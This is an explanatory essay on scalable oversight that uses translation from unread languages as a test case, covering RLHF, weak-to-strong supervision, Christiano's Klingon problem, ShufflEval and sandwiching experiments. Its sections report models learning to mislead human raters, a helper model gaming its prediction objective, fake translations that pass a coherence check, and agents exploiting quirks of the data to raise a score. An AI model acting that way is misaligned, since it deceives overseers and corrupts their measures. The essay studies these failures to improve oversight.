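# Cross-lingual supervision as a test of scalable oversight

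## How an unread language stands in for a superhuman output

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems well enough to train or trust them when their outputs are too hard for the supervisor to judge unaided. The supervisor is the person or model whose judgments train, accept or reject another system's outputs. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) concerns systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Testing a supervision method requires someone who can mark the outputs, but the problem only arises where nobody can. Cross-lingual experiments avoid this difficulty by giving supervisors outputs in a language they cannot read, or read much worse than the supervised model does, and having someone fluent mark them afterwards.

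### How human judgments train a model

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow requests. They then show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, and use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. Finally, the original model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the original model towards outputs that score well.

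The reward model gives every output a single number, r. In the usual version the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A one-point lead in score means a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model until the outputs that people chose score above the ones they rejected. The formula doesn't include correctness. If raters guess at random, their mistakes roughly cancel and the reward model learns little. But if they share a habit, such as the familiar preference for longer answers, the reward model learns it, and the last step then trains the original model to satisfy it. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" for this sort of reason. Where a program can check the answer, as it can for many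 mathematics problems, developers can do better by rewarding correct answers directly. They still rely heavily on human preferences for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a test.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when raters miss errors. They distinguished whether an output is correct, whether a person approves it, and how the training signal scores it. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF with a reward model built from public preference data, approval of the answers rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Raters accepted 46.7 percent of the wrong answers before training and 70.2 percent after it. Programs showed the same pattern, with approval up 14.3 points. The models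 were small and are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the direction.

These raters were short of time, and most of them could presumably have caught the mistake if given an afternoon. The worry about superhuman systems is that extra time will not help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no human can reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the request. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the general point in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that AI progress raises the difficulty of the tasks models can do, but not of the tasks people can reliably evaluate.

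Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes 75 percent or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, and they expect the volume of code to overwhelm human reviewers well before the code exceeds expert understanding. Experiments with unread languages mostly test the problem of understanding rather than volume, since a supervisor who cannot read Chinese cannot check even one sentence.

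### Two Chinese translations

Suppose an English speaker who knows no Chinese reads a sentence from a diabetes leaflet and has to pick the better of two Chinese translations. Her choice will help train a translation model. She can compare the translations' lengths and check whether the numerals match, but she cannot tell what either one means.

*Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* provides such pairs. It compared a professional's Chinese version of patient leaflets with a machine's and found the professional's much more accurate. The machine's version of "Stop smoking" received full marks, but its scores fell as the English grew harder, and a few of its sentences could have led a patient to delay care. The English speaker couldn't simply trust the human translator, though. In Spanish the professional was not significantly better than the machine, and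 one of the professional's sentences could have harmed a patient. Machine translation has improved a great deal since that study, which if anything makes the English speaker's job harder, because fewer of the remaining errors are visible.

In the analogy, the English speaker stands for humanity and Chinese for a domain beyond human judgment. The experiment also needs someone fluent in both languages to supply an answer key, which the real problem lacks. Burns and colleagues concede that their own experiments differ from the real problem in the same way, because nobody will have true labels for a task that humans cannot evaluate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) names the lack of true labels as a basic obstacle to showing that any oversight method works.

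The analogy holds only if the checker's judgments are used to score the experiment and never reach the supervisor or the training. Bowman and colleagues set the same condition for experts in general, who take part only at the end of each experimental cycle. They took the design from Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), whose suggested projects include having people fluent in only one language train an English-French translation model.

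### Three arrangements

Experiments differ in what the supervisor can read, and this changes which oversight problem they resemble.

With an **unread source**, the text is in a foreign language and the model explains it in the supervisor's own. The supervisor understands the explanation but cannot tell whether it is true, since a false explanation can be as fluent as a true one. This resembles the problem of getting a model to report honestly what it has learned from evidence that people cannot interpret themselves. The raters in the study by Wen and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem, as they had a persuasive English argument about a passage they had no time to read. In the extreme version, a thought experiment about Klingon, no bilingual speaker exists.

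With an **unread target**, the supervisor writes or reads the original and the model translates it into a language the supervisor cannot read. The supervisor knows exactly what the output should mean but cannot check whether it does. A manager who specifies a program but cannot read the code is in a similar position. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) starts from an unread-target case in which an English speaker has to decide whether a French translation of a COVID-19 protocol is good enough to pass on.

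*Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), by the same three researchers, reports a test of people in this position. 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish judged 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance, half of them sound and half in need of a bilingual's review. Without help, participants judged 73 percent of the sound translations and 51 percent of the faulty ones correctly. That is better than guessing overall, perhaps because English and Spanish share so much vocabulary, but a supervisor who approves about half of the faulty work is a poor safeguard. The most effective aid was a table of questions about the English text, each answered once from the original and once from a back-translation (the Spanish turned back into English by machine). With it, accuracy rose to 85 percent on sound translations and 69 percent on faulty ones. Aids like this are possible because supervisors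 who can't read the translation still have a trustworthy original to compare things with.

With an **unread answer**, the developer also has no original to compare the output with. For example, a user asks a question in Swahili and the model replies in Swahili, with content that the English-speaking developer did not choose. The closest oversight problem is supervising a system whose work its developers cannot follow. They can train it on cases they understand and hope that the good behaviour carries over, or they can ask another AI system to judge its work.

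*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 19,600 completions, half in English and half in Swahili, and gave them to a judge model, a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. The judge's instructions were in English. A Swahili-speaking annotator checked 200 of its decisions on whether an English and a Swahili completion meant the same thing, and agreed with 95 percent of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the figure covers only one fairly easy yes-or-no question, not the judge's decisions on stereotypes and sentiment. The check also required someone who spoke Swahili.

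### Measuring how much weak supervision recovers

An answer key lets researchers put a number on success. The most common one comes from Burns and colleagues, who used small models to supervise large ones, and it applies equally well to human supervisors. It needs three scores on the same test. The weak score is the supervisor's own performance. The weak-to-strong score is the performance of a stronger model trained on the supervisor's labels. The ceiling score is what the same strong model achieves after training on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

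PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

In an example with invented figures, the English speaker correctly picks the better of two Chinese translations 60 percent of the time. A strong model trained on her picks is correct 72 percent of the time, and the same model trained on a bilingual's picks is correct 80 percent of the time. The PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6. A value of 0 means the model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means her flawed labels trained the model as well as correct ones. A model that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative value.

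A PGR of 0.6 in this example still leaves the model wrong on 28 of every 100 pairs, and PGR doesn't show whether those errors involve a clumsy phrase or a wrong dose. The ratio also becomes unstable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 62, a one-point change in the model's score changes PGR by 0.5. Measuring the ceiling also requires fluent people to label training data, though only for a separate model used for comparison.

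The answer key can also leak into the experiment more subtly, through the researchers. Burns and colleagues report that they checked their methods against the true labels many times during development, and for that reason held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Two human researchers spent a week on a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. Each copy could send an idea to a server and get its PGR back, which won't be possible for anyone supervising a superhuman system. Their best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Anthropic says the trial was limited, but also notes that the agents tend to exploit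 peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

### Why researchers use languages for this

Researchers could build the same kind of experiment around chess or tax law. Translation has the advantage that people already depend on outputs they cannot check, so findings about how to supervise it are useful regardless of how superhuman AI develops. According to *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, most American hospitals can reach an interpreter by telephone but often have no quick way to get a written translation, so many clinicians resort to machine translation for patients' take-home instructions.

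Experts are also available to judge the translations. For *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, the hospital's medical translators scored machine output in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Researchers can also add errors deliberately. For *AskQE*, Ki and colleagues took correct translations into five languages, including Chinese, and had a model alter each one in eight ways, from misspelling a word to changing the meaning, so they knew how serious each error was before anyone tried to detect it.

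Bilingual experts' labels are an imperfect answer key, however. When five bilinguals labelled the candidate sentences for *Should I Share this Translation?*, their agreement was moderate (0.449 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The researchers kept the 20 sentences with the most agreement, but about one bilingual in five still dissented on the faulty ones. Dropping the more disputed sentences makes the scoring cleaner and probably makes the task easier than ordinary translation work.

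Languages also range from those that hundreds of millions of people read to those with hardly any written record, so researchers can vary how well the model knows the language and how many people can check its output. But reliable answer keys are harder to produce for languages with little written record. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes a test set built largely for languages with little data. The team had to send translations in 45 languages back for another round, and ran automatic checks for human translators who had copied the output of a commercial translation engine. If such copying goes undetected, the answer key comes from the same sort of system it is supposed to test.

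## Translating a language that no human can check

The makers of a test set can usually find someone who speaks the language, even if little has been written in it. In 2020 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what a developer could do if nobody spoke it. His example was Klingon, the alien language of *Star Trek*, which he imagined as real and untranslated. The developer has plenty of text in Klingon and in English, but no text exists in both languages and nobody speaks both. A language model trained on both collections becomes fluent in both languages.

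Such a model presumably has most of what it needs to translate, because predicting how a Klingon or English passage continues requires learning a good deal about what the passage means. The difficulty is getting the model to use this knowledge to help a reader. Christiano doesn't demand an English equivalent for every word. A translation could explain that a phrase is an idiom for great uncertainty, or that a word names a small animal, perhaps a bit like a frog, and note that the explanation is uncertain. He wants a training objective that rewards the model for explaining the text as well as it can.

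### Comparisons and debates

If the developer tries RLHF, an English speaker has to pick the better of two explanations of a Klingon sentence. Like the English speaker choosing between Chinese translations, she can't tell which is right, so her choices contain no information about Klingon. If she prefers confident explanations, the model loses reward when it admits it isn't sure about the frog.

Today a developer can often fill such a gap by hiring a rater who knows more, because language models have mostly learned things that some person already knew. Christiano expects this to stop working once models search over plans, or write code and learn from running it, since they will then learn things that no person knows. In his example, a model recommends a business plan on intuition. The owner can ignore the advice and perhaps fall behind competitors, or follow it and judge the model by the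 profits. Judging by profits raises an older worry in AI safety, that systems selected purely on measured results tend to push the world in unwanted directions and corrupt the measurements.

Debate is another proposal for supervising answers that a person can't check directly. Two models argue for opposing answers and break their disagreement into smaller questions until they reach one that a human judge can settle herself. In Christiano's counterexample, one debater claims that the word "qapla" means great success and the other that it means minor success, and there is no obvious smaller question to move to. The debaters could cite sentences containing the word, but each sentence is weak evidence, and they would first have to agree on what the rest of it means. They may not be able to cite anything useful at all. Someone who speaks Spanish and English can't list the books and conversations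 that taught her the force of a particular word, and a model's understanding of "qapla" may be just as hard to trace to its sources.

One reader of the proposal suggested that each debater submit an entire English-Klingon dictionary. The judge would draw a random Klingon passage and decide which dictionary helped her more with it. This deals with the problem of weak evidence, since a dictionary that is wrong about "qapla" should do worse over many passages. Christiano replied that repeated debates over whole dictionaries would probably take too many resources, and that the developer should instead train the dictionary alongside the language model. He also doubted that a dictionary could hold enough, since a person with only a Spanish-English dictionary is a mediocre translator, and thought a model that answers questions about meaning would be better. He thought the best standard for helpfulness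 was whether the judge could predict the next word of the passage. He pointed out that these changes turn the dictionary debate into the scheme he had already sketched.

### The helper model

That scheme adds a second model, the helper, which explains Klingon phrases in English and supplies other background. The developer trains it in parallel with the language model. At intervals, the developer picks a passage of Klingon, hides the next word, and asks a person who knows no Klingon to predict it with the helper's assistance. The developer scores her prediction against the hidden word and trains the helper to improve such predictions. Finally, a person uses the helper to evaluate proposed translations from Klingon into English, and the developer uses her evaluations to train a translator by reinforcement learning.

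This approach is attractive because researchers can check predictions of the next Klingon word against the text, even though nobody can check claims about what the text means. Christiano hopes that the best way to help an English speaker predict Klingon is to tell her the truth about the language.

Another reader saw that this could fail because the helper could get the person to predict the next word correctly without teaching her what the passage means. Suppose the passage is a list of fruit and the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could name the word, or it could falsely claim that the passage is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza.

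Christiano's safeguard is a prior, which here means a judgment of how plausible a helper's explanations are before anyone sees how well they predict. In the general version of his method, which he also applied to forecasting, training searches for the body of explanations Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(next word | passage, Z)

The sum runs over the sampled passages. P is the probability that a person assigns to the actual next word, taking the explanations as given. Nobody could make all these predictions by hand, so a model trained to imitate the person makes most of them. The first term is supposed to eliminate explanations that predict well for the wrong reasons.

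An invented example shows roughly how large a difference this term must make. With an honest helper, the person gives the right word a probability of 1/4 on every passage. With a cheating helper that names the word, she gives it a probability of 1. In base-2 logarithms the cheating helper gains 2 points per passage, or 2,000 points over 1,000 passages, so the person would have to find it less plausible by a factor of 2^2000 to cancel the advantage. That is feasible if the helper has memorised the answers, because its list of answers grows with every passage and each addition can count against it. But if it computes them, as the language model does, it stays the same size while its advantage keeps growing. Christiano, who called the scheme a "vague hope", concedes that without a correct prior the helper could be another copy of the Klingon language model, and that he has no credible way of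 representing a prior over complex programs.

He became a little more optimistic in the discussion that followed. He thought a crude prior might be good enough for translation, roughly that the helper should mostly explain what terms mean. The developer wouldn't need strong opinions about which meanings are more plausible. This seems right for the pineapple cheat, which is obviously not a definition. The prior helps less with a false explanation that looks like a definition. If "qapla" means minor success and the helper always explains it as great success, the person's predictions get worse only to the extent that Klingons write differently about the two.

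Critics also doubted that people can judge plausibility, since they do it badly even for simple statements. Defenders of the method answered that a person assisted by AI is the best available source of such judgments, and that the person might only have to say whether a change makes the explanations more or less plausible. They also saw an advantage over asking a model to predict and then explain itself, because nothing ties that explanation to the computation behind the prediction. With a helper, the person predicts from the explanations, so useless explanations show up as bad predictions.

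### Learning to translate from unpaired text

Engineers already had methods for training translation models without paired text. Christiano found them impressive but unsatisfying, because as far as he knew they couldn't produce a model that describes its uncertainty or explains a difficult phrase to a reader. He also saw no reason to think they used everything the model had learned, and they applied only to translation. They are still the closest thing to a working approach to his problem.

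The process usually starts with single words. For each language separately, a program gives every word a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the words that tend to appear near it, so that "shark" is close to "salmon" and far from "invoice". *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (Marchisio, Duh and Koehn, 2020) describes how one leading system matches the two sets of embeddings. For each word, the system computes the similarity to every other word in the same language and sorts the results, which gives the word a profile that can be compared across languages. Words with the closest profiles become the first entries in a bilingual dictionary. The system then finds the transformation that best lines up the two sets of embeddings according to this dictionary, uses the result to build a better dictionary, and repeats these two steps.

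To get from words to sentences, *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017) started with crude word-by-word translation and trained a model to represent sentences from both languages in a shared numerical space. Systems of this kind learn mostly from two exercises. One is denoising, in which the model has to restore a damaged sentence. *Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a version that randomly substitutes and reorders words, with different changes on every pass through the data.

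The other exercise is back-translation training. The current model translates a real English sentence into rough French. Training then treats the rough French as the input and the real English as the correct output, and does the same in the opposite direction. As the translator improves, so do the sentence pairs it makes for the next round. (The back-translations that helped English speakers judge Spanish guidance came from the same operation, used for checking instead of training.)

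This exercise can miss a mistranslation of "qapla". Suppose the model translates "great success" into the Klingon for "minor success", then translates that back as "great success". The English sentence returns intact, so the training pairs reinforce the error. The only evidence against it is that some of the resulting Klingon sentences may be unlikely.

Progress was still quick. Researchers usually measured it in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reported 15.56 for French to English. A few months later, *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) reported 28.1 on an English-French benchmark, more than 11 points above the previous best.

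### What happens when the texts differ

Most of these results came from favourable conditions, with related languages and news text on both sides. Marchisio and colleagues made the task harder for one of the best systems. They used United Nations documents, which exist in professional translation, and removed the resemblance between the two sides in stages. The BLEU scores were as follows.

| Training text | French to English | Russian to English |
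|---|---|---|
| Paired translations (ordinary supervised training) | 29.9 | 26.9 |
| The same UN documents without the pairing | 27.6 | 23.7 |
| Different UN documents on each side | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| UN documents in French or Russian, general web text in English | 3.9 | 0.7 |

Losing the pairing lowered the score by only two or three points, but losing the common subject matter lowered it drastically. The web text itself was usable, since the system scored 22.4 for French and 13.8 for Russian when both sides came from the web. The system probably failed to match word profiles across the two sources. A word's neighbours in a UN resolution are different from its neighbours on a shopping site, so its profile changes even within one language. The two halves of the UN collection shared 54 percent of their English vocabulary, while UN and web English shared about 26 percent.

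The failures were also erratic. For the mismatched French-English condition, Marchisio and colleagues ran the early steps ten times and compared the resulting dictionaries with a reference list of 2,000 word pairs. Accuracy was below 0.1 percent in five runs and above 15 percent in the other five, although the runs differed only by chance. When they continued from a successful start through the rest of the process, the final score was 17.4 instead of 3.9. So a mismatch of subject matter doesn't always ruin the result, but the researchers needed the reference list to measure which starts had worked. A developer working with Klingon would have no such list. They could discard the runs that produced gibberish, but would have trouble detecting one that produced good English with the wrong meanings.

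Klingon would probably be a hard case in all these respects. Sinhala and Nepali give some idea of the difficulty, because both use scripts unrelated to English and have little good-quality text. The system scored 0.2 on Sinhala and 0.4 on Nepali.

Methods have changed a great deal since. Developers now train one model on text in many languages before asking it to translate, and Marchisio and colleagues already noted that an early model of this type had produced the first good results for Sinhala and Nepali. Large language models translate better when the prompt contains a few sample translations, which normally come from people. In *Effective Self-Mining of In-Context Examples for Unsupervised Machine Translation with LLMs*, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed (2024) instead had the model find its own sample pairs in unpaired text and filtered out the poor ones. The translations were at least as good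 as those made with human samples, and beat other unsupervised methods by 7 BLEU points on average.

It's less clear how far this applies to Klingon. A large model trained on web text has very probably read many sentences next to their translations, as well as bilingual people's writing, even though the experimenters supplied no pairs. A later commenter on Christiano's problem proposed making use of this exposure. The developer would train the model to translate carefully and admit uncertainty on language pairs that people can check, such as English and Chinese, in the hope that the habit would carry over to Klingon.

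### Why text alone might be enough

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) worked out conditions under which unpaired text determines a translation. They belong to Project CETI, which studies sperm whales, and their problem is the same as Christiano's, except that the unknown language is whale instead of Klingon. They define a correct translation as whatever a mermaid fluent in both English and whale would say, even if the best she can manage is "(something about echolocation)".

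The learner has a large family of candidate translators, one of which always matches the mermaid's true translations. No candidate gives two different source texts the same translation. The learner also has a prior, which scores how plausible any piece of English is as a translation from whale. A language model could provide this score. Goldwasser and colleagues require only that the prior never completely rules out a true translation, so whales may talk about different things from people. The learner tries each candidate on all the source texts and keeps the one whose translations are jointly the most plausible.

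A toy example in Welsh shows how this can work. The English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea". The Welsh ones are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. *Bwytaodd* appears in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* probably means "sharks", because each is the only word in its language that occurs twice in one sentence. *Eog* appears with *siarc*, so it should mean "salmon", which leaves *bennog* as "herring".

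Goldwasser and colleagues generalise the example to random networks of facts, in which each sentence links two things. They prove that, with 99 percent probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of things that the English network covers, r is the number in the source language, m is the number of source sentences, and d is the average number of facts about each thing. The agreement α runs from 0, when the two networks are unrelated, to 1, when they agree on every fact they could share. More text shrinks the second part but not the first, which shrinks only if the networks agree more or contain more facts about each thing. If agreement drops from one half to one tenth, each thing needs 25 times as many facts to keep the first part the same size. A richer language is therefore easier to translate,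 so the result is more encouraging for Klingon than, perhaps, for whale communication.

Their other model does without any grammar. It relies on the fact that some statements, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in any language. A wrong translator will sooner or later turn a sensible source text into nonsense, and the learner can reject it. The error is at most proportional to

log |Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|))

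where log |Θ| measures how long a description the translator needs, α is now the share of texts that are nonsense on both sides, and |T| is the number of different texts in the source language. Translation becomes feasible when the rule for translating is short compared with the language itself. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, by constructing cases with ambiguities that the learner very probably cannot resolve.

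They illustrate the intuition with a translator that renders "reef" as "ocean basin". One sentence may sound fine, but the next mentions sea turtles, which don't live that deep. The translator could change the turtles too, but it would then have to change whatever the whales say about turtles, and so on until it got caught in its "web of deceit". This partly answers Christiano's complaint about debate, because adding up plausibility over all the texts that contain "qapla" averages the weak evidence automatically, without anyone having to cite it.

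The proofs concern highly simplified languages, though, and the experiments used randomly generated ones, with nine or ten items in the fact networks. Finding the best translator may also take far too much computation. A deeper problem is that the result depends on the prior, and a prior built from English text reflects what English speakers would say. If Klingons throw enormous parties for minor successes, the prior will favor "great success" as the translation of "qapla" in every passage, and more passages will strengthen the mistake. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the possibility that two beings could converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

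### Checking a whale translator

Three of the four researchers later proposed a test for such translators in *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025). They start from the fact that a fluent translation may be entirely made up. They gave several models a Santali article to translate, about a disused railway in the Indian city of Patna. GPT-3.5 returned an essay on wild animals and the courage of forest peoples, GPT-4 returned an account of the Sarna religion, and only GPT-5 wrote about the railway.

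Having a judge model score the English for quality doesn't solve this. When the models translated whole articles, a judge that saw no reference scored GPT-4o-mini higher than GPT-5. Many of the GPT-4o-mini translations that this judge rated 90 or higher out of 100 scored close to zero when a judge could compare them with the English version of the article.

Their alternative, ShufflEval, has the translator work on one segment at a time, such as a paragraph or a single animal's turn in an exchange, without seeing the others. A judge model compares the translated segments in their original order with the same segments in a random order, and picks the version that reads more naturally. It does this for ten random orders, twice each with the positions switched. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the original order. A translator that invents each segment independently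 should score about 0.5, because its inventions would be no more coherent in the original order than in a random one. In the railway example, GPT-4 wrote about a famine in Lanka, the International Day of the Disappeared and the history of dreams in successive paragraphs.

To test whether the ShufflEval score tracks accuracy, Paradise and colleagues used languages whose translations could be checked. Fifteen models translated 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little data, and the researchers compared ShufflEval with a score based on the English versions. The correlation between the two scores was 0.96 when averaged by model, 0.86 when averaged by language, and 0.54 for individual translations. They attribute some of the lower correlation for individual translations to noise, since the English articles aren't exact translations and ten shuffles give only a rough estimate. Even so,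 there is much better evidence for using the test to rank translators than for using it to decide whether to believe a particular translation, which a supervisor often has to do.

A second experiment used ten invented alien languages and gave correlations of 0.78 by model and 0.94 by language. GPT-5 designed these languages, judged the shuffles and was one of the translators. The translators also received long descriptions of each language and its speakers, so the test was rather unlike deciphering an unknown language.

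A good translator can fail the test. If cows mostly say "I'm here, where are you?", the order of their remarks hardly matters, and a perfect translation scores about 0.5. For supervision, it is worse if a bad translator passes. Paradise and colleagues give the example of segments that begin with increasing numbers, where a translator that renders only the numbers could get a perfect score, though anyone who read the output would notice the omission.

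A more fluent fake translation seems possible. A translator could recognise only the names and years in each paragraph and make up a believable local history around them. The names would keep the paragraphs on one subject and the years would keep them in order, so the translator could do well without understanding a single sentence. Paradise and colleagues accept that coherent text on a constant topic doesn't validate a translation. Reading the output wouldn't expose this translator either, since it would all sound reasonable.

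ShufflEval can also miss errors that are consistent throughout a text. The judge compares a translation only with rearrangements of itself, so an implausible claim appears in both versions and counts against neither. Mistranslating "minor success" as "great success", for example, would often leave the best order unchanged. Even GPT-5's railway translations contain a similar error. In its translation of the whole article, a minister renewed the line in 1962–63. In its paragraph-by-paragraph translation, he had two roads laid in those years because of unrest near the border. At least one of these must be wrong, but both fit the chronology. Paradise and colleagues recommend combining ShufflEval with other measures, and for simple animal signals they suggest adding observations such as location or feeding.

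They also argue theoretically that observing animals can replace experiments on them, such as playing recorded calls, which can distress the animals. If an observation costs 1/2400 as much as an experiment, a learner with a quarter of the experimental budget does at most about 0.05 worse, on a loss scale from 0 to 1. But the loss in this theorem is whatever quantity the researchers can compute from the translations and their observations. If they use ShufflEval, the theorem guarantees that the learner will find a translator with a nearly optimal ShufflEval score, but not that its translations are true.

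This matters more if developers train translators on the score, a use Paradise and colleagues have in mind. The correlation of 0.96 comes from models not trained to pass the test. Training on the score would favour any translator that keeps its segments in a recognisable order, even one that reads only the years and invents the rest.

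## Sandwiching: speakers of one language train a translator between two

In Christiano's thought experiment, nobody speaks both Klingon and English, so the developer would never find out whether a training method had worked. Ajeya Cotra proposed practising on tasks where somebody can check the results. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, she calls a model narrowly superhuman if it could outperform a particular group of people at some task, even if other people do better still. Her main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Its training data included far more about illness than most people have read, but when someone described their symptoms, it tended to imitate a random internet user. She asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could train it to give the best advice it can.

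Cotra's suggested experiment, sandwiching, places a model between less able people, who supervise it, and more able people, who score the result. In the translation example, people fluent in English and French first train a model to translate between the two. Researchers then try to match its performance using supervisors who are fluent in only one of the languages and barely know the other, or have only a dictionary for it. Cotra also suggests having people who can't program train a coding model, or having laypeople train a model to answer physics questions. She mentions that Lample and colleagues had already done something similar for translation with unpaired text, though without human feedback.

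The aim is to find a method of supervision that would still work if there were no bilinguals, since bilinguals are easy to hire and training a translator this way would otherwise make no sense. Cotra therefore wants methods that don't depend on anything specific to translation, and evidence that supervisors wouldn't have to do much more work if the model were 10 or 100 times larger.

She expects the supervisors to need some mix of four kinds of help. Developers can train other models to help people judge, for example by explaining that the French word *avocat* means either a lawyer or an avocado. Researchers can break a judgment into parts and divide these among many people, so that one person checks only the numbers and another only the names. The translator can explain its choices in terms the supervisors understand. Researchers can also train the supervisors and work out how to separate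 their good judgments from their mistakes.

The bilinguals can score the second model but can't help train it. In the discussion of her proposal, Cotra said she should have stressed this condition more, and agreed that it also excludes any data from the experts. Bowman and colleagues also rule out anything experts have already written. That would exclude a dictionary, because bilinguals wrote it, so Cotra's own example may not qualify. It would probably be best to run the experiment both with and without the dictionary, since the difference would show how much the bilinguals' knowledge contributed.

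### The example as an experiment

Cotra describes the translation example in a few lines. The version below fills in the details, partly from later experiments.

| | Bilingual run | Monolingual run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A pretrained language model | An identical copy |
| Supervisors | People fluent in English and French | English speakers who fail a short French test |
| Aids | None | Helper models, divided tasks and the translator's own explanations; a dictionary in a separate run |
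| Training signal | Sample translations, and choices between pairs of translations | Choices between pairs, made with the aids |
| End of training | When the bilinguals are satisfied | When the English speakers are satisfied |
| Scoring | Other bilinguals score new translations without knowing which model made them | The same |

The French test matters because English speakers can guess much of French from shared vocabulary. Another copy of the model, trained on choices that English speakers made without aids, would show what the aids add. The researchers would also have to keep their own knowledge of French from influencing the experiment, for example by fixing the aids before anyone scores a translation.

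Performance gap recovered, the usual measure of success, takes the supervisor's own performance as its zero point. Here the original model's performance when simply told to translate is a better zero point. A supervisor who knows no French can't translate into it at all, so measuring from the supervisor's score would count ability the model already had as a gain from supervision. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bilingual run produces acceptable translations 90 percent of the time, the monolingual run 85 percent, and the original model 80 percent. Measured from the supervisor's score of 0, the recovered share is 85/90, or 0.94. Measured from the original model's score, it is (85 − 80) / (90 − 80), or 0.5.

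Success would require more than a high score. The English speakers should reach that score on their first attempt, because the researchers will have learned something from the bilinguals' scores before any later attempt. They should also be right about when to stop, since a supervisor of a superhuman system will have to decide that without anyone to ask. And their translator's remaining errors should be no more dangerous than those of the translator the bilinguals trained.

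A general search of recent work on sandwiching found no published experiment on the English-French example, though one may exist. Most experiments described as sandwiching use other tasks.

### People, a model, and both together

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described sandwiching as untested. They ran a simplified version in which participants could talk to the model but not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts.

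They hired two groups of five people through a data-labelling company. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions ranging from school to professional level. The other answered questions from QuALITY about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit, too short to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with a chat assistant and then a different 100 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

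| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

So people with the model did about ten points better than the model at its best, and much better than people alone. These figures leave out the strongest person in each group. One scored 84 percent on MMLU without help and the other 89 percent on QuALITY, so neither was less able than the model, as sandwiching requires participants to be. Leaving them out keeps to that design, but it also hides cases in which the model's help is useless. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a supervisor of a superhuman system never would. This probably taught them little,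 as their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

According to their notes, many participants asked the assistant for individual facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, and looked for contradictions. On QuALITY they asked for quotations and searched the story for them. They still accepted some false claims that sounded plausible. They were also clearly bad at knowing when to stop, since the group's combined vote on an MMLU question was right only 81 percent of the time when it reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent.

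Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found that on MMLU, participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions presumably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that the extra turns lowered accuracy. But it raises the possibility that participants succeeded simply by answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't.

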